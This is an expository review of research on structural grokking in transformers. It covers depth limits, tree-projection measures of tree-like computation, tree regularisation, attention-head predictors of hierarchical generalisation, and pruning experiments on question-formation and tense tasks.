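Showing that a network has too few layers for a task requires a proof that no network of that depth can do it. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that, for transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, each additional layer allows some task that was impossible with fewer. In the paper's experiments, the theory closely predicted how many layers trained networks needed for tasks with particular chains of dependencies.

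*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) studies a task in which the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token beside it, and repeats this $k$ times. Assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computing, the number of layers an efficient solution needs grows with $\log k$, and trained networks showed the same threshold. Depth can therefore limit what transformers learn in practice as well as in theory.

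*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) notes another limit, which applies when inputs can be arbitrarily long. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise every regular language. These languages are simpler than context-free ones, since a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise them. But the sentences in the question data are short, so this limit doesn't explain why two layers fail there and six succeed.

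Two layers are enough in principle to pass the question test. In the first layer, attention can record at each auxiliary whether another auxiliary came before it, and whether "who" or "that" did. In the second layer, the question marker can attend to the auxiliary preceded by neither, if there is one, and otherwise to the auxiliary preceded by both. In "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", "don't" has only "who" before it, while "do" has both "who" and "don't", so the network would front "do". This is the contrived shortcut that can't be distinguished from the hierarchical rule using the dataset. The tense test is easier, because agreeing with the first noun is enough.

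So a two-layer network fails these tests because of what training leads it to learn, even though at least one successful solution is within its reach. Limited depth may still be the underlying cause. The language-modelling objective rewards a general way of tracking phrases, which helps with every word of the statement, but a shallow network may be able to learn only an approximation that works for common structures. The single peak near 70% at three layers is consistent with such an approximation.

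Training shallow networks on data that fit only the hierarchical rule would directly test whether they lack the capacity to generalise hierarchically. If two-layer networks then reached 100%, they would be able to learn a rule that passes the generalisation test, but tend to learn a different one when the data are ambiguous. Six-layer networks learn the hierarchical rule quickly from unambiguous data, but that is weak evidence about two-layer networks.

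### Why might deep networks fail?

Networks with eight or ten layers can represent anything that a six-layer network of the same width can, because the extra layers can leave their input unchanged, so too little capacity can't explain why they do worse. Ahuja and colleagues list the failure of deeper networks among the questions they did not explore. In their replication, as in those by Qin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, the language models trained on the question task had no more than six layers.

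Results for deep networks in related experiments are mixed:

| Experiment | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Murty and colleagues, language models, questions and tense | 10 | most runs never passed 80% |
| *Coloring the Blank Slate*, encoder–decoder with random initial weights, questions | 12 | accuracy peaked at 40–50% |
| Ahuja and colleagues, prefix language models with causal attention, questions | 12 | three of five seeds reached 100% |
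| Ahuja and colleagues, language models, simple agreement with 12 sentence types | 2 to 12 | no preference for the hierarchical rule at any depth |
| Zhao and colleagues, addition | 1 to 12 | chance of success rose with depth |

The prefix models are the most important exception, because they used the same question data and are the closest to language models. Their three perfect runs show that twelve layers don't prevent a transformer from learning to front the right auxiliary. The failure on simple agreement is weaker evidence about depth, because those networks were trained on too few kinds of sentence, and neither adding nor removing layers compensated for that.

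One possible explanation is that the training settings suited medium-sized networks. Deeper networks often need a different learning rate. Murty and colleagues do not report the strength of weight decay or where they placed **layer normalisation**, an operation that rescales each token's list of numbers to keep training stable. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* shows that the position of layer normalisation strongly affects how quickly grokking happens. This makes the explanation plausible, but that paper studies grokking in general and does not test the explanation on deep networks or grammar.

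The addition results show that similar training settings can work at twelve layers. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using the same width and initial learning rate as in the question experiments. Runs that generalised well appeared abruptly at three layers and became more common as depth increased. But they trained these networks without weight decay and on a very different task, so the same settings might still have been a poor choice for deep networks learning grammar.

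Deep networks might also need more training. Murty and colleagues ended every run on the English tasks at 300,000 steps, so a network that would have switched rules at step 500,000 would count as a failure. If deeper networks take longer to switch, the right side of the inverted U would move as training continued. The 12-layer networks in *Coloring the Blank Slate* still failed after up to 500 passes through the training data, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, because they were trained to predict only the output sentence.

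*Coloring the Blank Slate* suggests instead that its 12-layer networks had too many parameters for the amount of data. This explanation is less convincing for the 2023 experiment. Its 100,000 training examples of about 21 tokens each total roughly 2 million tokens. A ten-layer network has about 15 parameters per token, and a six-layer network has about nine. It would be surprising if a ratio of 15 usually prevented hierarchical generalisation while a ratio of nine usually allowed it.

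Finally, greater depth might make networks commit more firmly to whichever rule they adopt. As depth increased from three to six layers, Zhao and colleagues saw middling scores replaced by scores of 0% and 100%. If this trend continued at ten layers, a network that adopted the linear rule early in training might be less likely to abandon it. Murty and colleagues found that their deepest networks computed in a less tree-like way than networks of the best depth, which fits this explanation but also most of the others.

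The share of seeds that ever passed 80% accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, but the final accuracies of individual ten-layer runs would help. Scores near 0% would mean the networks had kept the linear rule, while scores near 25% would suggest they had memorised sentence patterns. If accuracy was still climbing when the runs ended, the networks may just have needed more training.

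## How is the tree-structuredness of a transformer measured?

Accuracy on novel sentences doesn't show how a network computes its output, because very different computations can produce the same output. A network that passes the tense test might track phrases or might just make the verb agree with the first noun. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed a way to examine the computation itself, and the same four researchers applied it to their grokking networks a year later. The method searches for the tree-structured computation that best approximates what a transformer does with a sentence, called the **tree projection**, and scores how tree-like the transformer is.

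### How much does a phrase depend on its context?

A tree-structured network combines the vectors (lists of numbers) for "my" and "walrus" into a vector for "my walrus", and combines that with the vector for the next phrase. For a phrase $p$ with a left part $p_l$ and a right part $p_r$, the network computes

$$g(p) = h\bigl(g(p_l),\, g(p_r)\bigr),$$

where $h$ is the same function for every phrase. No word outside "my walrus" enters this calculation, so the phrase gets the same vector in every sentence.

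A transformer has no such restriction, because attention can bring information from other words into the vectors for "my" and "walrus". But it may make little use of this freedom. To find out, Murty and colleagues compare two vectors for each **span**, meaning any run of neighbouring words:

- The **contextual vector** $v_p^S$ comes from running the network normally on the whole sentence $S$ and adding up the last-layer vectors of the words in the span $p$.
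- The **context-free vector** $\tilde v_p$ comes from the same sum after a second run, in which a mask stops the words in the span from attending to words outside it.

The mask applies only from a chosen **threshold layer** upwards. With a threshold of zero, it covers every layer and the second vector is context-free. With a higher threshold, some information from the rest of the sentence enters the span in the lower layers.

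The distance between the two vectors is the span's **span contextual invariance**, or SCI:

$$\mathrm{SCI}(S,p) = d(v_p^S, \tilde v_p), \qquad d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

This distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The name is confusing, because a *low* SCI means that the context makes little difference. The SCI of a whole tree $T$ is the sum over all its spans, including single words:

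$$\mathrm{SCI}(S,T) = \sum_{p \in T} \mathrm{SCI}(S,p).$$

The best tree, $\hat T(S)$, is the one with the lowest sum. The tree-structuredness score compares it with the average tree, and then averages over the sentences in a dataset $D$:

$$t_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{S \in D} \Bigl( \mathbb{E}_T\bigl[\mathrm{SCI}(S,T)\bigr] - \mathrm{SCI}\bigl(S, \hat T(S)\bigr) \Bigr).$$

### A three-word example

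"My walrus sings" has only two binary trees. One groups "my walrus" and the other groups "walrus sings". The three single words and the whole sentence belong to both trees, so their distances cancel when we compare the sums. Suppose the other two spans have these distances:

| Tree | Span found only in this tree | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| ((my walrus) sings) | my walrus | 0.1 |
| (my (walrus sings)) | walrus sings | 0.5 |

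Hiding "sings" from the network barely changes the vector for "my walrus", but hiding "my" changes the vector for "walrus sings" a lot. The tree that groups "my walrus" therefore describes this network better. The average over both trees is 0.3, and subtracting the better tree's 0.1 gives a score of 0.2.

Subtracting the best tree's distance from the average tree's prevents a misleading result. If a network represented each word independently of the others, every span would have a distance of 0, so every tree would fit perfectly even though the network wasn't grouping words into phrases. Its score would be 0, because the best tree would be no better than the average one.

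### Why the sum measures the fit of a tree

Murty and colleagues prove that the lowest sum of SCI values is an upper limit on the error of the best possible tree-structured network at imitating the transformer, so the method doesn't need to train such a network. A large enough tree-structured network could output exactly the context-free vector for every span in the dataset. Its total error, compared with the transformer's contextual vectors, would be the sum of the SCI values, and the best possible network can't do worse.

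The limit is exact if each context-free vector is the best single substitute for all the contextual vectors of the same span. With cosine distance, this means the context-free vector has to point in the average direction of the contextual ones. Murty and colleagues checked randomly sampled spans and found this approximately true on two of their three datasets.

However, the proof requires only that the imagined network exists, so the network could store a separate vector for every phrase instead of combining words systematically. A good fit therefore shows that the transformer treats phrases as units, but not that it has a general rule for building them.

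The method compares vectors, so the transformer's attention doesn't have to look like a tree. Information could take any route between the words of a phrase, as long as the result depends little on the words outside it.

### Searching for the best tree

A ten-word sentence has 4,862 binary trees but only 55 spans, so it is much quicker to calculate the distance for each span once and reuse it. Dynamic programming could then find the best tree exactly. It would start with the shortest spans and work upwards, using

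$$\mathrm{best}(i,j) = \mathrm{SCI}(S, S_{i,j}) + \min_{i \le k < j} \bigl[\mathrm{best}(i,k) + \mathrm{best}(k+1,j)\bigr],$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the span from word $i$ to word $j$.

Murty and colleagues note that an exact search is feasible, but their experiments use a greedy one that works from the top down:

1. For every place where the sentence could be split in two, add the distances of the two parts.
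2. Choose the split with the lowest total.
3. Repeat the procedure within each part until only single words remain.

This search can miss the best tree because it chooses each split without considering the splits further down. The distances of single words can also affect its choice, although they should make no difference. In the three-word example, suppose that "my" has a distance of 0.1 and "sings" a distance of 0.6. Splitting after "my" gives a total of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and splitting after "walrus" gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The greedy search would choose (my (walrus sings)), although the other tree has the lower sum when single words are left out.

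The algorithm also simplifies its estimate of the average tree. At each step, it picks one random split of the current span and subtracts the cost of the chosen split from the cost of the random one. The sentence's score is the sum of these differences. After the first split, the random splits all fall within phrases that the search has already chosen, so they aren't a sample of complete random trees. In the example with the misleading single words, the algorithm's expected score would be 0.65 − 0.6 = 0.05, compared with 0.2 from the formula.

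### Comparing the trees with correct syntax

A network can be tree-like but group the wrong words. When the correct syntax trees are available, the **bracketing score**, $t_{\text{parseval}}$, measures how well the tree projections match them. It is an F1 score, which combines two proportions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of phrases in the projected trees that are also in the correct trees. Recall, $R$, is the share of phrases in the correct trees that the projected trees contain.

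In "my walrus does sing", the correct phrases are "my walrus", "does sing" and the whole sentence. Suppose the projection groups "my walrus", then "my walrus does", then the whole sentence. Two of its three phrases are correct, and it includes two of the three correct phrases, so the score is 67%. One of the two matches is guaranteed, because every tree contains the whole sentence.

A bracketing score therefore needs a baseline. Murty and colleagues compared their projections with random trees and with trees that always branch in the same direction:

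| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projections | 75.6% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Always branching right | 75.2% | 58.1% | 69.7% |
| Always branching left | 30.2% | 17.9% | 26.0% |
| Random | 44.9% | 26.8% | 41.0% |

COGS contains artificial English sentences, M-PCFGSET nested operations on lists, and GeoQuery questions about American geography. The projections beat random trees on all three. But on COGS they were only 0.4 percentage points better than a rule that ignores the words, and on the other two datasets the rule did much better than the projections. So the projections contain information about syntax, but a high bracketing score on English-like sentences can also come from a general tendency to branch right.

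### How the method was validated

Murty and colleagues tested the method on encoder–decoder transformers. On COGS and GeoQuery, the networks translated sentences into logical forms, and on M-PCFGSET they computed the resulting list. The encoders had two, four or six layers, and the decoders had only two, so that most of the sentence processing would take place in the encoder. The researchers excluded the six-layer network on GeoQuery because it overfitted the small training set of 434 examples, which left eight encoders.

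Seven of the eight became more tree-like during training. The bracketing score also rose for all six encoders trained on COGS and M-PCFGSET. A more conventional method, training a probe (here a small transformer) to write out the correct syntax tree from the encoder's vectors, missed much of this change. On COGS, the probe's results for the four-layer encoder stopped improving after about 4,000 of the 100,000 training steps, while the bracketing score kept rising gradually. This may be because a probe can use any trace of syntax in the vectors, even if the encoder's own computation doesn't depend on phrases.

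One test checked whether the trees describe how words affect each other by adding noise to one word's input vector and measuring how much another word's final vector changed. In six of the eight encoders, noise had a larger effect when the two words belonged to the same phrase of the projected tree than when they didn't, even when the distance between the words was the same. With phrases from random trees, the two effects were similar. This is good evidence that the projections capture something real about these networks, because the test doesn't use masking or the correct syntax trees.

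They also trained a four-layer encoder with five seeds on COGS and GeoQuery, and compared checkpoints. Both tree scores correlated more strongly with accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts than in-domain accuracy did. They suggest choosing the most tree-like checkpoint when several have similar in-domain accuracy, which would not require test examples that reveal the correct rule. But on COGS, the tree scores and accuracy all tended to rise during training, so we would expect some correlation.

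The weakest results came from encoders trained to fill in missing words instead of producing a separate output. The tree-structuredness score rose in at most three of five such networks, and the bracketing score didn't improve in any. Murty and colleagues suggest there was too little data for this kind of training. The grokking networks also learn by predicting words, so the 2022 results gave little reason to expect them to become tree-like.

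### What can distort the score

The score is a difference, so it doesn't measure how well the best tree fits. In the three-word example, distances of 0.1 and 0.5 give a score of 0.2, but so do distances of 0.5 and 0.9, where context strongly affects both phrases. The score can rise because phrases in the best tree depend less on their context, or because other word groups depend on it more.

The sums also grow with sentence length. A binary tree over $n$ words has $n-2$ spans that can differ between trees, so a three-word sentence has one and a ten-word sentence has eight. If each span contributed 0.2 to the difference, the three-word sentence would score 0.2 and the ten-word sentence 1.6. We can therefore compare scores only on the same sentences, or on sentences of similar length and structure.

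The search only produces binary trees, so when a phrase naturally has three parts, it has to group two of them first. The bracketing score counts this extra group as an error unless the correct tree also contains it. Suppose the correct tree of a four-word sentence has only two phrases, the whole sentence and a group of three words. A binary tree of that sentence has three phrases, so its precision is at most 2/3 and its bracketing score at most 80%.

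The choice of threshold layer also adds uncertainty. Murty and colleagues describe their method as needing no correct syntax trees, and the search itself doesn't use them. But for the encoder–decoder networks they chose the threshold that gave the best bracketing scores, and computing those scores requires correct trees. This choice probably raised the scores somewhat.

The choice of threshold matters especially when comparing networks of different depths. A threshold of two leaves two masked layers in a four-layer network and eight in a ten-layer one. Masking can change the vectors in more layers of the deeper network, so the two scores might differ even if the networks group words in the same way. An alternative is to set the threshold at the same fraction of each network's depth, but this could rank the networks differently.

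### What changes with causal attention

The encoders in the 2022 paper used two-way attention, while the grokking networks use causal attention. With causal attention, a phrase at the beginning of a sentence never attends to the words after it, so masking them changes nothing. Its distance is always 0 (ignoring any marker placed before the first word), whether or not the network treats it as a unit.

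This causes a serious problem for the exact definition of the best tree. In a tree that adds one word at a time from the left, such as (((my walrus) does) sing), every group begins at the start of the sentence and has a distance of 0. The single words add the same amount to every tree's sum, so no tree can have a lower sum than this one. An exact search would therefore find this tree to be at least as good as any other for every sentence, whatever the network had learned.

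The score would then depend only on the average tree. It would rise as later groups of words became more dependent on their context, although it is meant to measure almost the opposite. If the search always chose the left-branching tree, the bracketing score would never change during training.

The greedy search partly avoids this problem. The opening part of each split has a distance of zero, so the search picks the split whose ending depends least on the words before it. For "my walrus does sing", it compares "walrus does sing", "does sing" and "sing". If "does sing" has the lowest distance, the search splits the sentence after "walrus" and finds the correct tree. For causal networks, the greedy search can therefore be more informative than the exact search it is meant to approximate. It still provides little evidence about whether the opening phrase is a unit.

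Letting context influence its representations of phrases also helps a language model predict the next word. In "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", the network has to predict "does" at the end of the relative clause, and this depends on "walrus", which is outside the clause. The last-layer vector for "sing" therefore needs to contain information about "walrus". A network that handles agreement well can't make its representations of phrases completely independent of context, at least not in the last layer, where the method measures them.

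Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, use a different measure designed for causal models. Let $h_j$ be the vector at word $j$, scaled to length 1, which can contain information about the sentence up to that point. For the span from word $i$ to word $j$, they calculate

$$\mathrm{SCIN}(i,j) = \lVert \mathrm{orth}(h_j, h_{i-1}) \rVert + \lVert \mathrm{orth}(h_{j+1}, h_j) \rVert,$$

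where $\mathrm{orth}(x,y)$ is the part of $x$ at right angles to $y$. The first term measures how different the vector at the end of the span is from the one just before the span. The second compares the vector at the end of the span with the one at the next word. Unlike SCI, a high value means that the span is independent of its context. For a phrase that opens the sentence, the first term is set to 0, but the second can still vary. The measure also needs no masked runs.

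Nandi and colleagues added a term based on this measure to the training loss. The term raises the independence of correct phrases and lowers that of other spans. They applied it to two of the eight attention heads in one layer. In four-layer language models trained for 500,000 steps, the term raised average accuracy over four seeds from 42% to nearly 100% on novel questions and from 47% to 90% on tense inflection. Accuracy on questions also levelled off after about 43,000 steps instead of 460,000. Making phrases more independent can therefore lead a network to the hierarchical rule. But the term uses syntax trees from an automatic parser, which give the network information about phrase structure that ordinary training on ambiguous sentences doesn't provide.

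Another approach, used in *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026), builds trees directly from the similarities between tokens' vectors. It links each token to the earlier token with the closest vector in the same layer, which respects the left-to-right flow of information in causal models. In language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the links formed compact groups of neighbouring tokens most often in the middle layers. However, the procedure produces a tree for any set of vectors, so finding a tree is no evidence that the network computes along one. It also measures which tokens have similar vectors, while tree projections measure whether a phrase's vector depends on the words around it.

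## Does tree-structuredness show which models will generalise?

Testing a network on novel questions shows which rule it has learned, but researchers would also like to be able to tell from its internals. In 2023, Murty and colleagues tried three internal measurements on the question and tense tasks, and concluded that tree-structuredness is "uniquely able to predict" structural grokking. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the score was highest at the depth where most runs succeeded.

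### Three internal quantities

The **weight norm**, the square root of the sum of a network's squared weights, measures how large the weights are overall. In earlier work on classic grokking, Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks the norm, helps networks generalise, and Liu and colleagues identified an intermediate range of norms in which grokking occurs. Murty and colleagues divided the norm by the number of layers to compare networks of different depths.

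**Attention sparsity** measures how narrowly the attention heads focus. If a head gives the tokens weights $a_1, \dots, a_k$, which add up to 1, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \ln a_i,$$

and the sparsity is the average of $-H$ over all heads and positions. A head that attends equally to ten tokens has a sparsity of −2.3, and one that attends to a single token has a sparsity of 0, the highest possible value.

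The third quantity was the tree-structuredness score, which measures how much better the best-fitting tree approximates the network's computation than an average tree does.

Murty and colleagues calculated all three every 3,000 steps, using 10,000 training examples for sparsity and the tree score. For each task they compared the shallowest networks, those of the best depth, and those of the greatest depth at which at least one run had succeeded:

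| Quantity | During training | Where it was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm per layer | grew at every depth | shallowest networks |
| Attention sparsity | grew at every depth | shallowest networks |
| Tree-structuredness score | grew at every depth | networks of the best depth |

The shallowest networks never generalised, so a large norm or narrow attention is clearly not enough.

The paper's introduction gives a different account, in which the norm and the sparsity increase with depth. Both statements about the norm could be true. If every layer had the same norm $r$, a network with $L$ layers would have a total norm of $r\sqrt{L}$, which increases with depth, but dividing by $L$ would give $r/\sqrt{L}$, which decreases. The two statements about sparsity are harder to reconcile. Either way, a quantity that only rises or only falls with depth can't single out an intermediate depth.

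### Correct trees in networks that fail

The bracketing scores complicate this result, because the best-fitting trees moved towards the correct syntax trees during training in every network, including those that never learned the hierarchical rule. By the end, they matched the correct trees at least as well as a baseline of trees that always branch to the right.

This is surprising because McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured networks generalised only when they used the correct trees. If the failing transformers also have roughly the correct trees, they must be missing something else. According to Murty and colleagues, the failing transformers follow their trees less closely.

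Two invented networks show how this can happen. For each, the table gives the distance between a group's vector in the full sentence "my walrus sings" and its vector when the rest of the sentence is hidden:

| | "my walrus" | "walrus sings" | Best tree | Tree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.10 | 0.50 | ((my walrus) sings) | 0.20 |
| Network B | 0.30 | 0.34 | ((my walrus) sings) | 0.02 |

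The correct tree fits best in both networks, so both get a perfect bracketing score. But in network B, it fits barely better than the alternative. The bracketing score depends only on which tree fits best, while the tree-structuredness score depends on how much better it fits.

A network could plausibly group words correctly and still front the wrong auxiliary, because tracking phrases helps it predict the statement whichever rule it uses to form questions.

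However, the failing networks may have learned less syntax than their bracketing scores suggest. Many training sentences are right-branching, so trees that always branch to the right contain many of the correct phrases. A network could match this baseline and still group words wrongly in centre-embedded sentences, which are the ones on which the two rules disagree. Bracketing scores for centre-embedded sentences alone would be more informative.

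### What does the score predict?

The 2023 comparison is too small to establish that the tree score identifies the best depth. It covers three depths on each of two tasks. If the score had nothing to do with generalisation and ranked the depths at random, it would still be highest at the best depth on both tasks one time in nine. The chance that at least one of three unrelated measurements would do so is

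$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^3 \approx 30\%.$$

Murty and colleagues had good reasons to expect tree-structuredness to matter, so chance isn't the most likely explanation. But tree-structuredness scores are difficult to compare across depths because the result can depend on the layer where masking starts.

It would be more useful to predict which runs will later switch to the hierarchical rule, but the 2023 results offer little help. The tree score also rose in the networks that failed, so a rising score doesn't mean a switch is coming. Murty and colleagues observe that tree-like computation emerges at the same time as structural grokking, so a rise in the score would give no advance warning.

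They also compared models of different depths rather than successful and failed runs at the same depth. A better test would be to train 50 six-layer networks on the same data, calculate each network's tree score soon after its training loss levels off, and check whether the score predicts the network's final accuracy.

The 2022 experiments with encoder–decoder networks come a little closer, because tree scores tracked generalisation better than in-domain accuracy did among networks of the same design. But that comparison covered only two datasets. Murty and colleagues left out the third because in-domain accuracy already predicted generalisation perfectly there. In structural grokking, in-domain accuracy stays at 100% throughout the wait for generalisation, so even the number of training steps would probably be a better predictor.

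### High accuracy with a low tree score

Ahuja and colleagues used the tree score to check their suspicion that sequence-to-sequence transformers had passed the tense test by using the first-noun shortcut. Their language model became steadily more tree-like during training, while the sequence-to-sequence transformer's score stayed low.

So a low tree score doesn't rule out high generalisation accuracy. The score may still have correctly reflected the rule the network used, if that rule was the first-noun shortcut, but confirming this requires other evidence. One could test the network on sentences such as "by the yaks my zebra swam", where the first noun is not the subject. A network using the shortcut would change "swam" to "swim" instead of "swims".

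The two networks also differ in other ways that could affect the score. The language model had four layers and causal attention. The sequence-to-sequence network had a six-layer encoder, and encoders normally use two-way attention. But two-way attention doesn't always keep the score low, since seven of the eight encoders in the 2022 experiments became more tree-like.

Ahuja and colleagues' probes are also difficult to interpret. They identified word categories with 99% accuracy in the language model but only 50% in the sequence-to-sequence network. The low figure is odd because a word's category is nearly always fixed. "Walrus" is a singular noun in every sentence, so a probe that could identify the word would also identify its category.

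In a standard encoder–decoder network, the decoder receives the statement only through the encoder's last layer. The sequence-to-sequence network reproduced familiar sentences almost perfectly, so its encoder must have passed on which words they contained. That information could be in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at a different word's position. The probes show that the two networks store information differently, but not that the sequence-to-sequence network lacks it.

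### Training for tree structure

To test whether tree-like computation causes hierarchical generalisation, researchers need to change how tree-like a network is and measure the effect on its accuracy. The 2023 comparison didn't do this. Nandi and colleagues came closer with tree regularisation, the extra loss term that raised the accuracy of four-layer networks on novel questions from 42% to nearly 100%.

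For each phrase in a parser's tree, the term compares the correct way to split the phrase in two with all the other ways. Let $s_q$ be the combined independence of the two parts when the split comes after word $q$, and let $p$ be the correct place to split. The loss for the phrase is

$$\ell = \ln\Bigl(\sum_q e^{s_q}\Bigr) - s_p.$$

Suppose the correct split of "my walrus sings" has a value of 1.5 and the other split has 1.0. The loss is then 0.47. Increasing the gap between them from 0.5 to 1.5 would reduce the loss to 0.20, so training widens the gap between the correct tree and the alternatives. The tree-structuredness score measures a similar gap, but it uses a different distance and doesn't require the best-fitting tree to be correct.

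The result is good causal evidence that this kind of training helps, but the improvement could come from more tree-like computation or from the parser's information about which trees are correct. Training networks towards incorrect trees, or rewarding them for following any tree closely, could separate the two effects.

Results from another kind of language model suggest that the correct trees matter. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes models that learn to write out a sentence's tree along with its words. These models did significantly worse on tests of syntax with trees that always branched left or always branched right than with real parses.

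If the networks that failed to generalise in 2023 already had the correct trees, tree regularisation might help mainly by making a network follow those trees more closely. If their trees were wrong for centre-embedded sentences, the parser's information could matter more.

The opposite experiment would be to discourage tree-like computation and see whether networks can still learn the hierarchical rule. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses a method that could be adapted for this. It concerns masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words, and adds

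$$\lambda \sum \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

to the training loss, where the sum covers pairs of grammatically related words and $\gamma$ measures the strongest attention between them. A negative $\lambda$ encourages this attention and a positive one suppresses it. If suppressing tree structure prevented structural grokking without harming in-domain accuracy, this would be much stronger evidence that the hierarchical rule depends on it.

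The benefits of tree regularisation also vary by task. On questions, accuracy levelled off more than ten times sooner. On tense, it levelled off after about 391,000 steps instead of 427,000, a small difference given the variation between seeds. In 16-layer language models trained on natural text, tree regularisation raised scores on two collections of grammar tests from 71.9% to 80.0% and from 72.2% to 74.8%. These gains are useful but far smaller than those on the artificial sentences.

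### Predicting the rule from attention heads

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) kept depth fixed and compared many seeds, but they looked at attention heads instead of tree scores. They analysed 79 six-layer language models after 300,000 steps on the question task. All had perfect in-domain accuracy, but they differed in which rule they followed on novel questions.

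The researchers searched the first three layers for heads that, at the marker that calls for a question, placed more than 20% of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of in-domain examples. They found at least one such head in 59 of the 79 networks.

If we count a network as hierarchical when its generalisation accuracy is above 50%, 76% of the networks with such a head were hierarchical, and 85% of the hierarchical networks had one. These percentages imply the following numbers:

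| | Hierarchical | Not hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Doesn't have the head | 8 | 12 |

The head helps predict whether a network is hierarchical, since only 40% of the networks without it were. But 53 of the 79 networks were hierarchical, so always guessing "hierarchical" would be correct 67% of the time, and using the head to decide would raise this only to 72%.

Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out networks. A predictor based on the head ranked a random hierarchical network above a random non-hierarchical one 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Five general attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did almost as well at 72%.

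Li and colleagues call these "main auxiliary-detecting" heads, but the in-domain examples can't distinguish them from heads that detect the first auxiliary, because the main auxiliary is also the first one in every in-domain question. This may be why 14 networks had such a head without being hierarchical.

These heads also didn't seem necessary for generalisation. Replacing their attention with an average pattern, or spreading it evenly over the available tokens, changed average generalisation accuracy by less than one percentage point. Other parts of the network may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the heads normally do nothing.

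Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 270 small networks that classified strings of round brackets. Under the **counting rule**, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The **nesting rule** also requires that, reading left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, while test strings such as `())(` satisfied only the counting rule.

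Some heads treated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones differently from the other positions. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings. The researchers compared this sign with two other predictors, again measuring how often each ranked a held-out network that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't:

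| Predictor | Settings seen before | New depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 85% | 73% |
| Five attention statistics | 88% | 75% |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 95% | 54% |

When the predictor had seen networks with the same settings, those settings predicted which rule a network learned better than any internal measurement did. The internal measurements were more useful only for new combinations of settings. The 2023 comparison needs a similar baseline. It compared networks only by depth, so once the best depth is known, the tree score adds nothing to the prediction.

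The bracket networks also show that an internal pattern can predict that networks will follow a rule while making them less likely to follow it. Li and colleagues found two main kinds of head that tracked nesting, both associated with the nesting rule. They then forced every head in a network to spread its attention evenly. Networks with one kind of tracking head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if they relied on those heads, but networks with the other kind followed it more often. Even a strong correlation between tree-structuredness and generalisation would therefore not show that tree-like computation produces the hierarchical rule.

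## What happens inside the network before it generalises, and why does it take so long?

Ahuja and colleagues switched off attention heads in copies of their networks saved during training. They found that some of the remaining heads could produce the right answers even when the full network still got nearly all the novel questions wrong. The hierarchical rule is therefore available long before the network follows it, which narrows down the possible causes of the delay.

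### How the pruning works

The networks have six layers with eight heads each, so 48 heads in total. Ahuja and colleagues gave every head a gate. An open gate leaves the head's output unchanged, and a closed gate replaces it with zeros. They froze the network's own weights and trained only the 48 gates, for 10,000 steps, to minimise

$$-\log p_g(\text{correct first word}) + \lambda \sum_{h=1}^{48} \Pr(g_h \neq 0).$$

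Here $p_g$ is the probability the gated network gives to the correct auxiliary, and $g_h$ is the gate on head $h$. The second term penalises every open gate. With $\lambda = 0.015$, a gate stays open only if closing it would raise the first term by more than about 0.015.

Training can't gradually adjust a switch that is either on or off, so each gate starts out random, with an adjustable chance of being closed. By the end, every gate is fully open or fully closed. The remaining heads and the rest of the frozen network form a **subnetwork**.

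The result depends on which examples the gates are trained on. Ahuja and colleagues tried three options, and the table shows what each one found in a network saved at step 15,000, when the whole network scored 30% on the novel questions:

| Examples used to train the gates | Rule they reward | Score of the subnetwork on novel questions |
|---|---|---|
| The ambiguous training data | either | 23% |
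| 100 of the 10,000 generalisation examples | hierarchical | 100% |
| The training data, plus 100 generalisation examples with the loss reversed | linear | 0% |

Reversing the loss on those examples favours a subnetwork that gets them wrong. The resulting subnetwork scored 0% on them but still had perfect in-domain accuracy, as the linear rule would. Pruning on the ambiguous data also preserved in-domain accuracy, although it removed about 80% of the heads.

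### Two rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the pruning on copies of the network saved every 1,000 steps. From about step 6,000, they could find a subnetwork that followed the linear rule, and from about step 9,000, one that followed the hierarchical rule. At step 9,000, the whole network still scored only 5% on the novel questions.

Only 3% of the run is over by then, so the rest isn't needed to make the hierarchical rule available.

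Both subnetworks could still be found at the end of training. The linear one occasionally got some novel questions right during the first third of the run but was stable after that. So the network as a whole came to follow the hierarchical rule more often without losing the parts that could produce linear behaviour. Results on tense inflection and simple agreement were similar.

A simple sum shows how a rule can be present without affecting the output. Suppose that, for "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", one group of heads adds 5 to the score for starting the question with "doesn't", and another adds 1 to the score for "does". The whole network chooses "doesn't". If we close the first group's gates, it chooses "does", although the second group is no stronger than before. (In a real network, later layers process the heads' outputs together, so their effects don't simply add up.)

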